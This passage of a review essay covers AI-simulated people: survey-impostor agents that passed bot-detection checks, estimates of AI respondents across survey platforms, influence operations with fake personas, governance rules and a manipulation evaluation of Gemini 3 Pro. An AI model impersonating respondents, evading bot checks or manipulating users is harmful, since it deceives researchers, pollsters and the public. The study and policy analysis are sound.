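Schwager and colleagues warn that their techniques could help someone run many accounts whose varied comments escape simple filters, or use people's public posts to impersonate them. They also acknowledge that the users never agreed to have a model copy how they write. But their measures compare texts, so they do not show whether readers would believe the imitation.

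An account that lasts for months must also stay in character. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) gave small models eight political personas and scored how well the models kept to them in replies to 180 r/changemyview threads. But even a perfectly consistent persona can be a caricature of the group it imitates.

### Impostors in surveys

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys as an invented person with a given age, gender, race, education, income, state and party. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

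A few dozen fake answers could change which candidate leads a poll in a close race. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leader. So few would have been enough because the leads were small. In a poll of that size, a two-point lead is about 32 people, so 33 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

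The agent did not need to represent the population faithfully to do this. Westwood states that the aim was to produce individually plausible respondents, not to match the distribution of opinion. The agent knew more state capitals than a typical American, and it never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos.

The agent could also distort experiments without being told to. One experiment asked whether the United States should strike another country. Among real people, 50% supported a strike if the country was not a democracy, and 41% did if it was. For the agent, the figures were 57% and 23%. If one respondent in ten were such an agent, the measured difference would rise from 9 points to about 11.5, and the researchers would probably welcome the stronger result.

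Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for an autonomous agent to complete one survey than to remain on a platform that checks identities and watches how accounts behave over time. They distinguish these agents from people who use AI to help with their answers and people who give an agent a link to a survey. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is important. Westwood showed that an agent can pass a survey's checks, but this is not evidence that many do.

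Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for such evidence on seven platforms. They used five tests that caught all the standard AI agents they tried but rarely flagged people they had surveyed in person.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
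| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch MTurk | 41.0% |

These figures are rough estimates of AI use. The samples had between 76 and 205 people, and someone who pastes in an answer might fail a test without using AI. The rate on Prolific was not significantly higher than the rate in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers another study, which concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating online survey data, though two of the study's authors work for Prolific.

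More capable agents might evade the tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only one agent consistently did, and its designer knew all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, while people took 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Westwood's agent cost about five cents, so fraud with simpler agents could be profitable wherever checks are weak. A government trying to distort a poll would not need to make a profit, but it would still have to get its accounts onto the platform.

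People who use AI to help with their own answers are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% admitted using AI for such questions. These people belong to the groups they claim, but a model may have written some of their words.

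### When simulations help to write their own benchmark

Researchers check silicon samples against human surveys, so AI answers in those surveys can make the simulations look more accurate than they are. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly human answers comes from models that respond just as the silicon sample does. If the true human figure is $p$ and the simulated figure is $s$, the survey will report $(1-c)p+cs$, and the apparent error of the simulation will be

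$$s-\left[(1-c)p+cs\right]=(1-c)(s-p)$$

If 20% of the answers are fake in this way, a 10-point error will look like an 8-point error. Rectification has the same problem, because it corrects the simulation towards a figure that is partly simulated.

The effect is probably still small on the better platforms. Verasight's human polls provided several of the comparisons in earlier sections. Perhaps 6% of its respondents in Zhang and colleagues' sample were suspect, after allowing for the rate at which real people fail the tests. If all of them were AI agents that answered like the silicon sample, a 10-point error in the silicon sample would be measured as 9.4 points. At the rate found on CloudResearch MTurk, it would be measured as about 6.

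Dishonest people can damage the benchmark for subgroups without AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 people, open to anyone who signed up. Pew used questions with only one believable answer to identify 18% of respondents as bogus, and 10% of the whole sample claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Only about 1% of answers to an open-ended question were probably AI-written, though less obvious AI-written answers may have gone undetected.

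Bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to be young or Hispanic. The questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents. A simulation of Hispanic Americans could therefore seem inaccurate because many people in the human sample are not Hispanic, or accurate because it matches their false answers. Surveys that recruit a random sample offline largely avoid this problem but cost more, and saving that money is a large part of simulation's appeal.

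### Influence operations with invented people

Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent people. Some of these campaigns failed to attract an audience. In 2024, for example, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and articles for websites posing as news outlets. Most of the operation's posts received little or no response.

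A fake news site has to publish passable articles, which it can do without an accurate model of what any demographic group thinks. However, better impostors may have escaped detection.

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, may have planned to use simulation in a way closer to what people fear. Internal documents that Vanderbilt University researchers made public in 2025 describe a system for profiling people and running realistic false personas. GoLaxy denied building a bot network. The documents show that the company wanted to combine profiles with personas, but they are not evidence that doing so changes minds.

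### Whether fidelity holds impostors back

So far, impostors seem to have found it harder to get and keep accounts and reach an audience than to invent a believable person. Faithfully imitating a group does not seem to have been their main obstacle. The Reddit accounts persuaded people without writing like the forum's members, and Westwood's agent could distort a poll without matching public opinion.

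Fidelity could matter more as the number of impostors grows. Westwood points out that a sample made up entirely of agents with partisan instructions would look obviously fraudulent. A few dozen fake answers can go unnoticed in a poll of 1,500 people, but to escape detection, several hundred would have to reproduce the usual differences between groups and disagreements within them. Researchers want the same patterns in a silicon sample. An impostor who talks at length with members of the group it claims to belong to might need similar accuracy.

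Researchers could test the risk to surveys without contaminating a real one by mixing simulated respondents into copies of a completed survey, using models of varying fidelity, and asking analysts to find them. If analysts noticed crude simulations that made up 5% of the sample but missed faithful ones that made up 30%, greater fidelity would let someone fake more of a survey without being detected.

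For online discussion, researchers could run the test of impostors' posts described earlier on volunteers who know that some accounts are AI. Each argument would stay the same, but it would appear to come from an unspecified author, a persona based on a group label, or a persona based on interviews with consenting members of the group. Detecting a rise from 17% to 20% in the share of people persuaded would take about 2,600 people per version, compared with the roughly 160 posts per condition on Reddit. Fidelity would matter if the interview-based persona persuaded more people than the label-based one, especially among real members of the group.

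## Rules and release choices that could limit misuse

A researcher and a propagandist can ask a model the same question, so a rule that stops one from asking it will usually stop the other. They are easier to tell apart before and after the simulation. Rules can limit what researchers release, set conditions on whom an organisation simulates and why, require honesty about where results came from, or restrict what someone does to real people afterwards.

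### Weights, data and licences

GPT-4 and open-weight models could predict the effects of messages with only ordinary persona prompts, and anyone can run open-weight models privately. Researchers who don't release their own trained models therefore withhold only what the extra training added.

Training can make a model much better at predicting opinions. Suh and colleagues used it to cut their largest model's distance from real answers by about a third. But they trained on group percentages of the kind that pollsters publish, so someone with similar tables and enough computing power could repeat the work. Keeping the weights private would make a manipulator spend time and money doing so, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking the model.

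Releasing only group results has a similar weakness, because it protects participants much better than it protects the groups they belong to. A table of how Black Republicans answered 500 questions reveals no individual's answers, but it is the data this kind of training needs.

In 2024, Park and colleagues planned to give open access to their interview-based simulations' combined answers on a fixed set of tasks, and access to individual simulations only after a review. The main reason to restrict individual data is privacy, since a two-hour interview may reveal an illness or a divorce. Persuasion is a smaller concern because digital twins still capture differences between people too poorly to help much with it. Reviews cost money and slow down outsiders who want to check the results.

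*Distribution-First Population Simulation* relies on a licence to limit misuse. Its code, results and a pool of characters based on Turkish survey respondents are available, but the licence prohibits targeting individuals and profiling voters. About 77% of the characters have a unique combination of values, so the pool keeps much of the detail in the survey answers.

A licence binds only people who use the released materials. The method the paper recommends, asking an open model for a population's distribution of answers, requires nothing from the release. Even people bound by the licence can run everything on a private computer, as in the paper's main experiments, where nobody would notice a breach. "Voter profiling" is also hard to define, since the paper itself tries to predict votes in a national election from people's values. The clause is most likely to deter a company that sells its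 services openly and can be sued, while a propagandist would ignore it. It might also lead a cautious political scientist to drop a legitimate study.

### Conditions on the people who commission simulations

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations in public policy. The first concerns marginalised groups. A simulation that claims to predict such a group's behaviour should play no significant role in a decision unless its developers meet three requirements:

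- They collected the data for calibrating it together with the group.
- They checked it against what members report about their own lives.
- They disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture.

Historical records are not enough for the check, because discrimination may have shaped them. If welfare offices used to turn immigrants away, for example, the records would make it look as if few immigrants wanted help.

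The second precondition is participation. The people simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the results before officials act on them. The third is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the model. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge the use of the results. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested a simulation, and to update those reports with its later uses and failures.

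Meeting these conditions would cost much of the money that simulation saves. A government that has recruited immigrants to design and check a simulation could ask them about the policy directly. It might still need the simulation for questions that no participant can answer, such as what happens to rents if thousands of households move at once.

The preconditions bind only those who accept them. Luo and colleagues think that voluntary guidelines can work because few people build or use such simulations so far. They may work for agencies that want public trust, but a government planning deportations, as in their example, has no reason to invite immigrants to help improve its simulation. A simulation that immigrants helped to improve for housing policy could also serve a later government that wants to deport them. The reports would reveal that use only if the later government declared it.

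Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, wrote rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. If a party wants to understand how voters form and defend their views in conversation, they accept only focus groups of real people led by a human. If it wants to compare messages or strategies, the requirements depend on how much damage a wrong answer could do:

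| Use of the result | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Persona prompts, or personas based on real data |
| Reversible decisions, such as how to allocate resources | Personas based on real data, with a check on some real people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | A simulation calibrated with real people, and a human test before anything goes out |

In their invented example, a party's simulation suggests that message A is the most engaging of three, but swing voters in live groups respond better to message B. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, rewrites the parts about cost and tests the new version on real people. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli says some decisions, such as whether to enter an alliance, are too risky to base on simulated voters.

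These requirements mostly protect a party from its own mistakes, and a manipulator who followed them would produce more effective propaganda. Novelli and colleagues therefore add three prohibitions that apply however accurate the simulation is. Parties should not simulate a rival's voters to design attacks, use simulated people to refine messages that discourage a group from voting, or optimise disinformation on a simulated focus group.

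Novelli and colleagues concede that the prohibitions are "not self-enforcing". The ban on designing attacks is also hard to apply, because a party could run a simulation to learn which attacks on its own message work, and its opponent could run the same simulation to plan one. They suggest that parties document each simulation, have separate teams commission and interpret it, and allow outside audits of high-stakes uses. An auditor could ask why a party had simulated its rival's supporters, but the party would have to answer only if it had agreed to audits.

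The table also conflicts with privacy, because it requires simulations for riskier decisions to be based on more real data. In politics, this often means data about people's political opinions, and Novelli and colleagues want explicit consent for using it where the law requires it. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from an American industry body, advises researchers to tell participants clearly if their data may be used in a simulation. If older consent forms do not cover this, researchers should consider whether to use the data at all.

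### Saying that nobody answered

Professional bodies have rules against passing off simulated opinions as those of the public. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. Under the code, simulated respondents do not count as participants, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey" (AAPOR, 2026). AAPOR (2026) also ended the fixed five-year cycle for reviewing the code, which should let it respond faster to new methods.

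Researchers who combine human and simulated answers must say so, give the number of human responses and describe how they generated the rest. In the earlier tax example, the pollster would have to report 500 human answers, not 10,500. A sample of 500 people has a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with about 1 point for 10,500 people.

AAPOR's code also requires researchers to describe how humans checked the AI's work, but it lets them state that this information is unknown or unavailable. A researcher who buys simulated answers from a secretive vendor could comply without any evidence that the answers are accurate. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report that AAPOR commissioned. They see serious risks in using simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work.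 But they wrote their guidance for people who design surveys, not for vendors.

The ICC/Esomar International Code (2025) is mandatory for members of Esomar, a global association for market and opinion research, and of other associations that adopt it. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, researchers who publish findings must tell the public if they used synthetic data or AI.

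The code also requires researchers to tell people at the start if a synthetic persona is collecting data from them. The Reddit experiment did not include this disclosure. The code requires separate consent for "non-research activity", meaning direct action to change the attitudes, opinions or behaviour of people whose personal data someone has collected or analysed. This would stop a pollster from quietly passing respondents to a campaign that wants to persuade them. It would probably not cover a campaign that simulates 1,000 people and sends the winning message to a million others, because the campaign has no data about the people it is trying to influence.

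Disclosure takes honest researchers only a few sentences, and publishers can add some pressure. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why a website that combines polls excludes simulated ones. Excluding them makes it harder for a simulated result to pass as public opinion. These measures don't affect a propagandist who uses a simulation privately and publishes only the message.

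### Laws and company policies

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A message that moves average opinion by half a point would rarely harm any one person that much, but Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

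The ban is also a better fit for chatbots that manipulate people directly than for simulated audiences, which have no contact with the people a campaign wants to influence. It restricts research little, because the Act exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research. The Act also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. A manipulator who runs an open model through fake accounts would break this rule and rely on not being caught.

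The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, restricts how advertisers target political ads. Someone who simulates Catholic pensioners to find a persuasive message still has to deliver it to real ones. The regulation forbids using profiles based on sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, to target political ads online. Advertisers may use other personal data only if they collected it from the person and obtained explicit consent for political advertising.

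This rule applies whichever model the campaign used, and it does not restrict simulation for research. But a campaign can still place its ad on a Catholic newspaper's website, which requires no personal data. The regulation also does little about fake accounts, because their owners are unlikely to declare their posts as advertising. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, so honest campaigns can no longer advertise there either.

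AI companies can regulate what customers do in private, before any message goes out. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and impersonation. Anthropic relaxed its policy in September 2025 to allow more political content, but kept its bans on deception and on targeting voters. A political party that used ChatGPT to compare its own slogans would seem to break OpenAI's rules as written, even if it met all of Novelli and colleagues' requirements.

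A company can close an account for misuse, but it first has to recognise the purpose of the user's requests. Blocking every question about how a group would react to a leaflet would stop a lot of research. A company could instead ask customers who run many simulations to identify themselves and state their purpose, which would deter some misuse and place only a modest burden on researchers. But anyone unwilling to do so could switch to an open-weight model.

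### Testing models before release

Google's 2026 evaluation of harmful manipulation shows what a developer can measure. Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly trying to push them towards one choice. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, with some participants. With others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

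The researchers measured changes in belief and then asked participants to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. To avoid real harm, they invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so afterwards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet in most comparisons, the instructions to manipulate did not make the model significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other people was associated with more.

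The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. When it had no manipulative instructions, it strengthened people's existing preferences about supplements less than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that seems harmless on one subject or in one country will be harmless elsewhere. But studies on this scale would be hard to repeat for every new model.

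The evaluation covers a model that manipulates the person it is talking to. It explicitly excludes the use of AI as a tool for other influence campaigns, so it does not test whether simulating an audience helps someone choose messages. No major AI developer appears to have published a test that treats accurate simulation of subgroups as a risk.

Such a test should measure whether a model can predict which groups will react most strongly to a message, because tailoring messages depends on that ability. Developers could use experiments that researchers complete after a model's training ends, so the test would require few new participants. GPT-4 predicted differences between groups much less accurately than overall effects, so if a new model predicted those differences well, developers would have reason to test its messages on real people. Publishing the scores would help researchers choose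 a model but also help manipulators, so a developer might share them only with outside evaluators.

Simulated people can also make safety tests cheaper and less risky. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated users and found manipulative tactics more often than in conversations with real users, probably because the two groups behave differently. This error is tolerable in a first check because it produces false alarms rather than false reassurance. But such a check only counts tactics, and in the human studies these counts were poor predictors of whether people changed their minds. Predicting that would require simulated users who behave more like real people, so a rule against building them would also hold back safety testing.
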